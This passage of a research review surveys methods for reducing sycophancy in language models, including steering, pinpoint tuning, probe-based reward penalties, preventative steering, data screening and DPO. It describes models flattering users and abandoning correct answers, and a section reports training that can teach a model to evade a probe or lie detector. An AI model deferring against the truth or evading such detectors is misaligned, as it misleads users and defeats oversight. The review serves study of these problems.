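Research on emotion directions gives a more specific reason to expect a harsher tone when deference is reduced. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering the model towards positive emotions such as happy and loving made it more sycophantic. Suppressing those emotions made it less sycophantic but harsher.

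A follow-up on Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B replicated only part of this. Adding a direction for the emotions happy, loving and proud made both models more sycophantic. Subtracting it strongly made Qwen harsher, but Gemma did not become harsh at any strength. The trade-off between sycophancy and harshness may therefore depend on the model.

The same experiment tested whether warmth could be separated from compliance, which was represented by stories about people-pleasing and seeking approval. In Qwen, the compliance direction raised sycophancy from about 20% to 80%. Once the part it shared with positive emotion was removed, it lowered sycophancy slightly, to about 18%. The positive-emotion direction still raised sycophancy after the part it shared with compliance was removed. Replies stayed warm throughout, so it may be possible to reduce deference without making a model cold.

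This does not show that approval-seeking plays no part in sycophancy. The two original directions had a cosine of roughly 0.7, and removing the shared part from both leaves two directions with a cosine of about −0.7. These point in largely opposite directions, so we might expect one to raise sycophancy and the other to lower it. The shared part belongs to both original directions, so the experiment can't show whether its effect comes from warmth or compliance. The drop in Qwen was also small, from 20% to 18%.

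A training experiment gives stronger evidence that warmth and deference are linked. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on 3,667 chatbot replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound warmer without changing their content. On questions about general knowledge, misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rate averaged 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'.

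The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The warm models already made more errors without such a belief, so only about 3.6 points of this gap are specific to it. When users said they were sad but did not suggest an answer, the gap was 11.9 points, so a test with emotionally neutral questions would underestimate the gap.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies to check whether any change of style would increase errors. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Differences in length did not explain the warm models' errors either, because the average gap was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

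These experiments increased warmth and measured deference, so they don't show what happens to warmth when an edit reduces deference. But a model can be both firm and polite. When Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma, for example, it apologized to the user and still kept its correct answer.

### Deference in subtler forms

If an edit removes only the most obvious kind of deference, the remaining cases may be harder to spot. In *Beacon*, Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the better of two prewritten replies to a user's message, one principled and one sycophantic. They steered Qwen 2.5 7B with a difference in means computed from answer letters, as in Contrastive Activation Addition.

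On 45 new items, accuracy rose from 66.67% to a reported 75.76%. Hedged sycophancy, in which a reply avoids open disagreement through cautious wording, grew from 26.67% to 63.64% of the remaining failures. These percentages represent very few cases:

| Why the model preferred the sycophantic reply | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| It was emotionally reassuring | 7 | 2 |
| It hedged to avoid disagreement | 4 | 7 |
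| It was more polite | 3 | 2 |
| It was better written | 1 | 0 |
| All failures | 15 | 11 |

(Eleven failures would give an accuracy of 75.56%. No whole number of correct answers out of 45 gives 75.76%, so the reported figure is probably a small error.)

Hedged failures rose by only three, which could easily be chance. Much of the jump in their share comes from the fall in other failures. If the number of hedged failures had stayed at four, they would have made up half of the remaining eight. The labels are also uncertain because the tested model normally classifies its own failures in this benchmark. If the steered Qwen did so, steering could have changed the labels as well as the choices.

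The test also measures which reply Qwen prefers, not what it writes. It therefore can't show that steering makes Qwen hedge in conversation, and it can't support *Beacon*'s claim that steering reduces sycophancy without harming fluency.

Stefan Coetzee, a software engineer, describes a similar pattern in a 2026 case study on the forum LessWrong. Coetzee calls it symptom substitution, meaning that suppressing one form of sycophancy causes another to appear. Coetzee gave Claude written instructions not to use a list of flattering and hedging phrases, and a program blocked any reply that contained one. The intervention did not edit the model's activations or weights.

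After the phrases had mostly disappeared, Coetzee noticed that Claude still softened claims near sensitive topics and was more sceptical of some people's claims than of others'. After further instructions against this, Claude accepted a faulty analogy without checking it and based an analysis on it. Coetzee logged seven failures in all, and Claude noticed none of them.

This is weak evidence that one form of sycophancy replaced another. The report covers one user, has no comparison without the instructions, and doesn't count the subtler failures that occurred before the instructions were introduced. Those failures could have been there all along and become noticeable only once the flattery was gone. Claude also helped write the report, and LessWrong's automated filter rejected it for that reason.

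Coetzee proposes a better test, which would compare an unedited model with versions instructed to avoid one, two or all three forms, and with an internally edited version. If substitution is real, suppressing only the flattering phrases should make the subtler forms more common than in the unedited model.

Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that their edit to reduce factual deference also reduced excessive praise for users' work or excessive validation of their views. Even if the edit doesn't increase either behavior, a developer who measures only factual deference could wrongly conclude that the model is no longer sycophantic.

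### How to test whether the model is still helpful

In the most direct test, the user states the correct answer in one conversation and a wrong answer in a matched one. The difference between the model's rates of agreement with the two is a useful score. Suppose a model agrees with 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones, a difference of 35 points. If an edit lowers these rates to 60% and 25%, the difference is still 35 points, so the model defers less but is no better at telling true claims from false ones. An edit that lowered them to 90% and 25% would raise the difference to 65 points.

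Most studies of steering against deference don't test whether the model still agrees with users who are right. They count how often it agrees with users who are wrong, and that count falls even if the model has simply become contrary. Kelkar and colleagues did include true claims, but only eight. Ma and colleagues' results suggest also testing cases where the user supplies evidence, since a model may accept a correct answer stated without evidence but ignore evidence that should change its answer.

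Tests of sycophancy on matters of opinion also need to include both a statement and its opposite. Llama-3-8B agreed 90% of the time with Buchan's statement that books are better than movies, and disagreed about as often with the opposite statement. It therefore seems to have had a stable preference, though the first result alone would look like sycophancy.

With some answer formats, an edit that makes a model disagree more in general can appear to reduce sycophancy. Yang and colleagues noticed that 200 of their 300 held-out questions had "Agree" and "Disagree" as the options. Suppose an edit lowers the log-probability of "Agree" relative to "Disagree" by 1 on every question. If "Agree" is the sycophantic answer on 70% of questions and "Disagree" on 30%, average sycophancy appears to fall by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, even though the edit is unrelated to the user's views. Yang and colleagues therefore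 repeated the test with the options in the opposite order and measured the push towards each answer letter separately.

General benchmarks such as MMLU are more common in this research and can reveal broad damage, but they aren't enough on their own. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, apart from the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Their extra errors appeared in open-ended answers and were more frequent when users wrote emotional messages. Multiple-choice tests also can't detect hedging, harshness or repetition.

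Open-ended replies need separate scores for sycophancy and coherence, since incoherent text may count as a refusal to agree. Yang and colleagues used a judge model for both scores. They also compared the perplexity of 40 held-out prompts with and without steering, at every layer and strength, to check for damage without relying on the judge.

Researchers often try many strengths to find one that reduces deference, then check for side effects only at that strength. This can miss how the side effects change with strength. In Buchan's results, Llama agreed with 33% of the statements on sycophantic topics and 78% of the correct facts at a strength of 1. Doubling the strength reduced the first figure to 9% but the second only to 72%. At a strength of 4, about a third of the replies were no longer valid answers.

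## Can internal directions guide training itself?

Several methods fall between editing a finished model and retraining all of it. They use a model's internal components and directions to choose which weights to train, score replies, keep the model from learning an unwanted trait, or screen the training data. The finished model then runs without steering, which avoids the damage that strong steering can do to its text.

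### Fine-tuning only selected heads

Pinpoint tuning trains only the attention heads that contribute most to deference. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, proceed in three steps:

1. They run the model on a conversation in which the user challenges an answer with "I don't think that is true, are you sure?", and on a matching one with "I do think that is true, are you sure?"
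2. They copy one head's output from the second run into the first. The head's score is the resulting change in how strongly the model favours an apology over a reply that stands by its answer. They repeat this for every head and average over many conversations.
3. They fine-tune the highest-ranked heads on example conversations and freeze the rest of the network. In the examples, the assistant keeps its answer if it was correct and revises it if it was wrong.

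Only about 4% of the heads in Llama-2-13B had a noticeable effect. Disabling them one after another cut the share of challenges that led to an apology from 100% to 18%, but accuracy after the challenge rose only from 30% to a little over 40%. Training these heads worked much better. The table compares this method with fine-tuning every weight on the same examples, showing the sycophancy rate under pushback and the accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems.

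| Model | Sycophancy rate: before, full, pinpoint | GSM8K accuracy: before, full, pinpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 78.8%, 20.0%, 19.7% | 24.7%, 14.6%, 23.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 81.1%, 15.9%, 13.3% | 33.9%, 25.3%, 35.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 76.3%, 13.9%, 8.7% | 49.5%, 45.3%, 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.4%, 21.6%, 15.3% | 42.6%, 32.5%, 43.8% |

Pinpoint tuning reduced deference at least as much as full fine-tuning and harmed performance in mathematics much less. It changed only 1.3% of the weights in Llama-2-13B. The tuned model's accuracy was about the same after the challenge (47.6%) as before it (47.0%), so the tuning didn't simply make the model keep its first answers.

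Some of the damage from full fine-tuning may come from a change in answer format. Mistral's accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 65.8% to 8.2%, far below chance, so the model had probably stopped answering in the format the test expects.

The choice of heads mattered less than the name "pinpoint tuning" suggests. When Chen, Huang and colleagues trained 64 random heads in Llama-2-13B, the sycophancy rate fell to about 26%, four fifths of the drop they got with the selected heads. They also tried LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. LoRA involved no selection of heads, yet it lowered the rate to 20.3% and scored slightly higher than pinpoint tuning on GSM8K and StrategyQA. Most of the protection for general ability therefore seems to come from limiting how much the training can change. Selecting the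 right heads adds a smaller but useful reduction in deference.

The training also had little effect on other forms of sycophancy. On questions of opinion, Llama-2-13B chose the answer that matched the user's views 83.5% of the time before training, 81.3% after pinpoint tuning and 80.7% after full fine-tuning. This may be because all the training conversations involved pushback, and there is evidence that stated opinions influence the answer partly through other heads.

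### Pinpoint tuning in newer models

Two retests from 2026 found weaknesses that the original experiments could not have shown. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) trained 32 heads of SmolLM3-3B and tested the model on 100 true-or-false questions, with and without a user's opinion. Adding the opinion changed 24% of answers before training and 3% after. Ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic examples did about as well, with 1%.

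They then changed the system prompt to also ask the model to predict how many people would answer "true". Under this prompt, the model with the tuned heads was 12 points less accurate than the original when the user gave an opinion, and 15 points less when the user gave none. The model trained on synthetic examples improved in both cases. Mytsyk and colleagues conclude that training so few heads on a single instruction format taught behaviour that doesn't transfer. They trained each model only once, and they tuned the heads through LoRA instead of changing them directly, so the failure may not be typical.

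*A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026) used pinpoint tuning as a baseline on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Pinpoint tuning changed the share of opinion answers that suited the user by less than two percentage points on every test, much as in the original Llama result. The comparison is a little unfair because a Llama model generated the training conversations, which may not match what Gemma knows.

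O'Brien and colleagues train only about 3% of the neurons in the MLP layers. They choose these neurons by training a linear probe for sycophancy on sparse-autoencoder features and converting its weights back into scores for neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of answers that suited the user fell from 91% to 50% on questions about language research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on politics. The larger model showed the same pattern, with a rise from 74% to 86% on politics. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as reducing sycophancy on all three topics.

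The scores of 50% could also come from guessing, since the questions have two options. The rise on politics makes it doubtful that the training removed a general tendency to side with users. There was also no test with randomly chosen neurons, even though randomly chosen attention heads had produced most of the benefit.

### Penalizing sycophancy in the reward

The reward model used in preference training is itself a language model, so researchers can probe its activations. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe to recognize sycophantic replies from the reward model's activations, then subtracted its score from the reward:

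R′(t) = R(t) − λS(t).

Here t is a prompt with its reply, R is the original reward, S is the probe's sycophancy score and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a flattering reply has a reward of 2.0 and a sycophancy score of 3, while a frank one has a reward of 1.5 and a score of −1. With λ = 0.25, the flattering reply gets an adjusted reward of 1.25 and the frank one gets 1.75, so the frank reply now ranks higher.

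The probe needed only about 400 labelled examples. Some of these concerned facts, which users sometimes got right, and Papadatos and Freedman labelled a reply to them as sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong. They added these examples because a probe trained only on opinions would penalize every agreement, including agreement that the Earth is round. They chose λ so that the penalty typically varied three quarters as much between replies as the original reward did.

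To test the new reward, they had another model, OpenChat-3.5, write up to 32 comments on a poem and kept the one with the highest reward. They measured how often the comment was more positive than neutral feedback, both when the user liked the poem and when the user disliked it. The gap between the two rates is a measure of sycophancy. For Starling-LM, an existing chatbot, the rates were 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 points.

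Choosing among more comments widened the gap under UltraRM's original reward but narrowed it when the penalty was added. With a second reward model, Starling-RM, choosing among more comments narrowed the gap even without the penalty, and the penalty narrowed it further.

Papadatos and Freedman used the new reward to choose among finished replies but did not train any chatbot on it, so their results can't show what a model would learn from it. The probe may also be detecting strong opinions rather than sycophancy, because in its training data on poems, the sycophantic comments were strongly positive or negative and the others were neutral. Picking bland comments would also narrow the gap, and the researchers did not check whether the chosen feedback was still useful.

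### Adding the trait during training

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a stranger use of persona vectors, called preventative steering. Developers add the sycophancy vector to a model's activations while fine-tuning it on data that might make it sycophantic, then stop adding it when training ends.

This can work because training changes the weights only as far as needed to fit the examples. Suppose the examples would fit best if the model's activations scored 3 points higher along the sycophancy direction. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights change until they supply all 3 points, and the model becomes sycophantic. If steering supplies 2 points during training, the weights need to supply only 1, and only that 1 remains when steering stops. Steering by the full 3 points removes the pressure to learn sycophancy, while the model can still learn other things from the same examples.

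The same arithmetic predicts that preventative steering on harmless data will leave the finished model less sycophantic than it was. If the examples would cause no shift and steering adds 1 point, the weights must shift by −1 to compensate. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, observed this when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary medical data. Preventative steering lowered the model's sycophancy score from slightly above zero to about zero and hardly changed its accuracy on MMLU.

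They also compared the method directly with steering after training, though for hallucination, not sycophancy. They taught the model 1,000 recent facts, which also made it more willing to invent answers, and then found the steering strength at which each method brought hallucination back to its original level:

| Method | Accuracy on the new facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without steering | 93% | Not reported here |
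| Steering after training | 37% | Substantially lower |
| Preventative steering | 79% | Preserved |

The difference is probably because steering after training pushes every activation away from the values the weights were trained on. Preventative steering is applied only during training, so it doesn't disturb the finished model.

### An independent test of preventative steering

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, confirmed that the method preserves MMLU accuracy, which varied by no more than 2.1 points across steering strengths. But the method only partly prevented sycophancy. Fine-tuning on sycophantic examples without steering produced sycophancy scores of 89% to 100%. With steering at the highest strength, the scores were still 27.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, 59.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76.4% in Qwen2.5-14B.

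One possible reason is that Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all layers. Another is that a persona vector captures only part of the behaviour, as Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's patching experiment suggests. If so, the model can still learn the trait from the examples through directions that the steering doesn't cover.

The method also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. With the sycophancy vector, the success rate of attacks from the HarmBench benchmark rose from 8.2% to 11.9% in Llama and fell from 20% to 14% in the smaller Qwen. It didn't change in the larger Qwen, but that model's compliance with unsafe requests from another benchmark rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these changes may be noise. They are still a reason not to assume that nothing else has changed when the MMLU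 score is stable.

Neither experiment measured whether the finished models keep correct answers under pressure. The scores come from a judge that rates sycophancy as a general trait.

### Screening the training data

A persona vector can also help developers find harmful examples before training starts. For each example, they compare the reply in the training data with the reply that the model would have written itself:

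projection difference = (a(training reply) − a(model's own reply)) · v,

where a is the average activation over a reply and v is the sycophancy direction. Suppose one training reply scores 5 along the direction and the model's own reply scores 4, while another training reply scores 3 and the model's own reply 0. The first looks more sycophantic, but the second, with a difference of 3, would change the model more. Developers would remove that one first.

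*Concept Influence* (2026) tests this on datasets, such as flawed medical advice, that can make a model misbehave well beyond their own topic. It compares the approach with influence functions, an older method that estimates how each example affects the trained model and needs more computation. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the examples with the highest projection differences reduced sycophancy more than removing those chosen by influence functions in every setting. In Llama-3.1-8B, filters based on a vector also did better than influence functions.

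Yang and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole stages of training. They compute a sycophancy direction, check that steering along it can increase or decrease sycophancy, and then measure how strongly each stage's data activate it. They treat strong activation as suggestive, since data can activate a direction without strengthening the behaviour.

Screening can fail when no particular example causes the problem. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public training data, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. The model's sycophancy rate under pushback rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, its preference-training stage, a much larger rise than Yang and colleagues typically found at the preference stage. Yet only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs of answers involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those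 showed sycophantic agreement.

Blank and colleagues tried to use activations to find the responsible pairs. They computed how DPO changed the model's activations on average, then looked for pairs whose better and worse answers differed in the same direction. In earlier research, discarding 30,000 such pairs had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but discarding up to 60,000 made little difference to sycophancy.

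The source was the models that had written the answers. In about half the pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the other from Qwen3-0.6B, which is far less sycophantic. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the rate reached 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, it fell to 0.6%. A random 75,000 pairs produced the full effect, so developers could discard over 70% of the data and see no improvement.

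The vector used for this screening includes everything DPO changed, so a persona vector might pick out somewhat better candidates. But if any large random sample teaches the behaviour, better ranking is unlikely to solve the problem. Blank and colleagues instead suggest taking the preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic.

### Can training satisfy the probe without reducing deference?

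The main objection to training against an internal reading is that the reading may improve while the behaviour stays the same. Suppose a probe has weights (1, −1), and only the first number in the activation represents deference. The activation (2, 0) has a score of 2. Training could lower the score to 0 by changing the activation to (0, 0), which removes the deference, or to (2, 2), which leaves it untouched. Both changes reduce a penalty on the score by the same amount. The model could also learn to defer to the user in wording that the probe doesn't detect.

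A 2026 student project at Stanford found, in one small setup, that penalizing a persona-vector reading during reinforcement learning lowered the reading without clearly reducing deference. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that training with a lie detector can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector. The detector responded mainly to whether a reply was true, but it also relied on incidental cues, and the researchers could write a reply by hand that exploited them.

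In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct its own false statements, using probes to supply the reward. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text written by the model being trained. Changes in the trained model's own activations therefore affect the score only if they change what it writes, so a move from (2, 0) to (2, 2) on the same text would not change the score. Papadatos and Freedman's penalty would have the same protection, because their probe sits in a separate reward model. Neither design prevents a model from learning wording that misleads the probe.

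The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false statements, though this still shows that a probe can be a useful training signal. The rest came from using the probes at run time to find and correct false statements as the model wrote, choosing the best of 32 proposed corrections.

The objection applies less to preventative steering because it doesn't reward a low reading. Screening doesn't either, unless developers keep rewriting examples until they pass. For deference on factual questions, developers can check any of these methods without a probe by counting how many correct answers the trained model abandons under new forms of pressure.

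## Do internal edits beat prompting and retraining?

Developers can also reduce deference by instructing a model not to defer or by training it on better examples. The few direct comparisons suggest that retraining usually reduces deference more than steering does, while prompting works well in some models and not at all in others. Steering has improved quickly, though, and the best methods now beat prompting on a general test of controlling what a model writes.

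A fair comparison would test every method on the same model and held-out questions, tune each one with similar effort, and measure helpfulness as well as deference. Genadi and colleagues searched for the best steering strength and number of heads, then compared steering with a system prompt that had no effect on Gemma and about half the effect of steering on Llama. A similar search over prompts might have narrowed the difference.

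Few studies of deference come close to meeting this standard. Ma and colleagues compare steering with two kinds of training but leave out prompting. Mytsyk and colleagues compare several training methods but not steering or prompting. Genadi and colleagues do not retrain their models.

### Breaking the link between opinion and truth

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei and colleagues attached made-up user opinions to questions with known answers, then fine-tuned models to give the correct answer whatever the opinion.

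Suppose half the claims in the training data are true, and the user agrees with half of the true claims and half of the false ones. A model that follows the user then gets half the examples wrong, so training pushes it to ignore the user's opinion. In this data, the opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds that a claim is true. That ratio is correct for the synthetic examples but too low for real users, who often know something about their question.

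Mytsyk and colleagues applied this method and four others to SmolLM3-3B, using the same 800 true-or-false training questions. Before training, the user's opinion changed 23 to 24% of the model's answers. The table gives the results on 100 test questions:

| Training method | Answers changed by the opinion | Change in accuracy when the user gives an opinion | Training computation (10¹⁷ operations) |
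|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 1% | +22 points | 0.11 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 3% | +19 points | 0.11 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 4% | +13 points | 9.37 |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 5% | +17 points | 6.85 |
| SMART | 17% | 0 points | More than 1.10 |

SMART searches for good lines of reasoning and trains the model on them. The other four methods' scores differ by only a few questions, so their ranking could easily change in another test. The methods differ much more clearly in the resources they require.

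The Bayesian Truth Serum is a scoring rule that needs no correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and each time also predicts how common the answers will be. The main part of an answer's reward is

log(actual share of the answer / predicted share).

Suppose the typical prediction is that 90% of the answers will follow the user, but only 70% do. An answer that follows the user then scores log(0.7/0.9), about −0.25, while one that disagrees scores log(0.3/0.1), about 1.10. A second part of the reward encourages accurate predictions.

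Under an ordinary prompt, this method did not reduce deference in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B or Gemma-3-4B. In Phi-3-mini, it lowered the share of changed answers by 9 percentage points, but Mytsyk and colleagues had used the correct answers to choose that version of the model by hand. In SmolLM3, rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well as the full reward, which their theory doesn't explain. The method may be useful when correct answers are unavailable, but there is little reason to use it otherwise.

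### Preference training against deference

For each pair of better and worse answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) tries to lower

−log σ(β × [log(p(better)/p₀(better)) − log(p(worse)/p₀(worse))]),

where p is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, p₀ is the original model's probability, and β is a constant. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the difference in brackets is log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.39. Only this difference matters, so the loss can fall even when both answers become less likely.

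Pandey used DPO to train Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B against deference, with 1,000 pairs of replies to trivia questions. In half the prompts, the user proposes a wrong answer and the better reply corrects it. In the other half, the user is right and the better reply agrees, so a model that always disagreed would choose the worse reply half the time.

After training, agreement with wrong users fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. If these rates come from Pandey's 50 held-out questions, Mistral went from agreeing 14 times to once, and Gemma from 26 times to 14. Each training run took 30 to 60 minutes on one graphics processor. Pandey does not report the trained models' general ability or how often they agreed with users who were right.

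As a control, Pandey trained other copies of the models on the same prompts but chose the "better" reply at random. This sham training shows what DPO changes in a model when there is no consistent preference to learn. Pandey reports its effect on the internal measurements but does not report its effect on the rate of deference.

DPO can also increase deference, depending on the training pairs. Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B trained with ordinary DPO, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original in Pandey's tests. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo with six methods that contrast better and worse answers, and each made it at least as sycophantic as its original DPO training had. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase. Developers who use preference training for other purposes should therefore check whether it has also changed deference.

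### Does training remove deference or hide it?

Pandey also tested whether DPO changed the models' internal signal that a user is wrong. When probes trained on user claims had to classify isolated statements, their AUROC was almost the same as before:

| Model | Before training | After training against deference | After sham training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

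Both changes are within the 0.05 margin that Pandey set in advance. The Gemma result is less reassuring, because its probe started only 0.174 above chance and lost about 15% of that. Pandey's best probe for the same model, at a later layer, scored 0.83, which would have made a loss easier to detect.

A much larger model shows a similar pattern. Meta built Llama-3.3-70B from the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but updated the later training. Agreement with wrong users fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of attention heads that ranked highly both for user errors and for isolated false statements fell only from 57 to 51, out of 72. This comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since Meta's update may have changed many things at once.

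Removing the direction for user errors raised agreement with mistaken users by 27 percentage points in the newer model but only 10.5 points in the older one. Pandey concludes that training "masks but does not remove" the mechanism.

Removing the direction would make the newer model agree with users who are wrong about 30.5% of the time, undoing three quarters of the improvement. Anyone with the weights could make this edit. Pandey also suggests that some prompts might restore the old behaviour, but doesn't test any.

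However, the persisting signal is also necessary for correcting a user. If training had erased the information that a claim is wrong, the model could resist errors only by disagreeing with everyone. Removing the direction may have a larger effect on the newer model because that model makes better use of it.

Another result from Mistral fits this more optimistic explanation. Before DPO, removing the direction for user errors slightly increased the gap between the model's responses to true and false statements. After DPO, the same edit shrank the gap by 18%. The trained model seems to rely more than the untrained one on the same information for both tasks.

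I'd be careful with the word "masks" because Pandey's measurements follow the signal that the user is wrong, not the pull towards the user's answer. To show that training only hides deference, researchers would need to find that pull intact in the trained model. They could test whether the opinion heads that Chen, Ying and colleagues identified still carry the user's answer as strongly as before training, and whether new kinds of pressure bring the deference back.

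### Training and steering on the same models

Ma and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison between retraining and steering. They trained four models both to resist unsupported pressure and to update on evidence, once with DPO and once with supervised fine-tuning on only the better answers. They also steered the same models. The table gives the percentage-point changes on TruthfulQA for yielding to pressure, updating on a reference note, and updating when the user presents the note as their own claim, in that order.

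| Model | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning | Best steering setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −20.8, +11.9, +11.9 | −33.4, +9.0, +3.7 | −9.4, +4.5, +1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −21.8, +14.5, +6.4 | −19.6, +10.2, −0.3 | −4.4, +1.3, +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −8.1, +2.1, +1.8 | −26.1, +1.7, −2.9 | −10.3, +6.2, +9.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +17.5, +6.9, +13.2 | −5.3, +2.8, +2.7 | 0.0, +1.3, +1.3 |

DPO did better than steering on all three measures in both Llama models. In Gemma, steering did better than DPO, and supervised fine-tuning reduced yielding the most. So the best method depends on the model, although training reduced yielding the most in every case.

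The comparison probably makes steering look better than it is, because each steering result is among the best of 18 settings, while each training method has one result. The test set is also small, so a 9.4-point drop in yielding in Llama-3.1 amounts to five of the 53 questions that the model first answered correctly. Ma and colleagues also scored the steered models differently, by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers.

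Retraining also had drawbacks. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1's first answers by 9.2 points, while DPO left it unchanged. Qwen3 already resisted pressure well, but DPO on pressure examples alone made it yield more on all four question sets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. When the training data included examples of both behaviours, Ma and colleagues still found a trade-off between them in 7 of 16 cases for DPO and 6 of 16 for supervised fine-tuning.

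Fine-tuning did not always win in earlier work, since Contrastive Activation Addition did better in Llama 2's written answers.

### Steering against prompting on a general benchmark

There is more evidence on steering and prompting in general than on deference. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced a test in which a model has to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. The main dataset has 500 concepts for each network location tested. A judge model gives every answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

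score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero for any quality makes it zero, so an edit can't score well if it forces in the concept but ruins the answer. Wu, Arora and colleagues also chose the steering strength on half the instructions and tested it on the other half, which avoids tuning and testing on the same data, a common problem in studies of deference.

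Prompting came first in their tests and fine-tuning second. Difference-in-means steering and sparse-autoencoder features were far behind. The table combines these results with later ones, as collected by Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, for edits at layer 20 or across all layers:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.71 | Not tested |
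| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference in means | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Steering vector trained with RePS | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| HyperSteer | 0.74 | 1.09 |
| Prompt Steering Replacement | 0.87 | 1.12 |

Much of the early gap came from how researchers chose the direction. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains a steering vector on preferences both for and against a concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the score of sparse-autoencoder features by selecting those that strongly affect the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) used labelled data to choose features and came close to the benchmark's LoRA result.

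HyperSteer trains a separate network to produce an edit for each instruction, and it slightly outscored prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte's Prompt Steering Replacement has a larger lead. They looked at what a successful prompt does to a model's activations, and found that it changes some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. Unlike ordinary steering, their edit therefore varies with the activation:

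h′ = h + α × ReLU(w · h + b) × v.

If w · h + b is 3 at one token and −1 at another, the first token gets a shift of 3αv and the second gets none. Training sets w, b and v so that the steered activations match those of a model given a successful prompt. The best version makes such an edit at every layer.

The original conclusion that prompting beats all steering methods therefore no longer holds for this benchmark, though the simpler edits used in most studies of deference still score far below prompting. In Gemma-2-2B, the new method scored higher, but its answers fitted the instruction noticeably less well.

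It's less clear whether the method would reduce deference. Heyman and Vandeputte tested it on persona traits, including sycophancy, but only to strengthen them. At equal coherence, the edit produced a higher average trait score than prompting in all three models. The margin was about one point in the two Llama models and 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B. Those averages also include evil behaviour and hallucination, and researchers have repeatedly found it easier to increase sycophancy than to reduce it.

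The edit also requires successful prompted answers to copy. A system prompt that has no effect on deference overall might still work on some questions, and the answers to those questions could serve as training examples. But if prompting rarely works, there will be few examples.

Instructions can also fail when a user overrides them. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that their method could keep suppressing a concept under jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's instructions) that defeated a prompt telling the model to avoid the concept. An edit against deference might likewise hold up better than a prompt when users insist on agreement, but this needs testing.

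### What developers do in practice

In April 2025, in the best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. In its account of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. It promised changes to its training and system prompts, more testing by users before release, and broader evaluations, but the account did not propose editing the model's activations.

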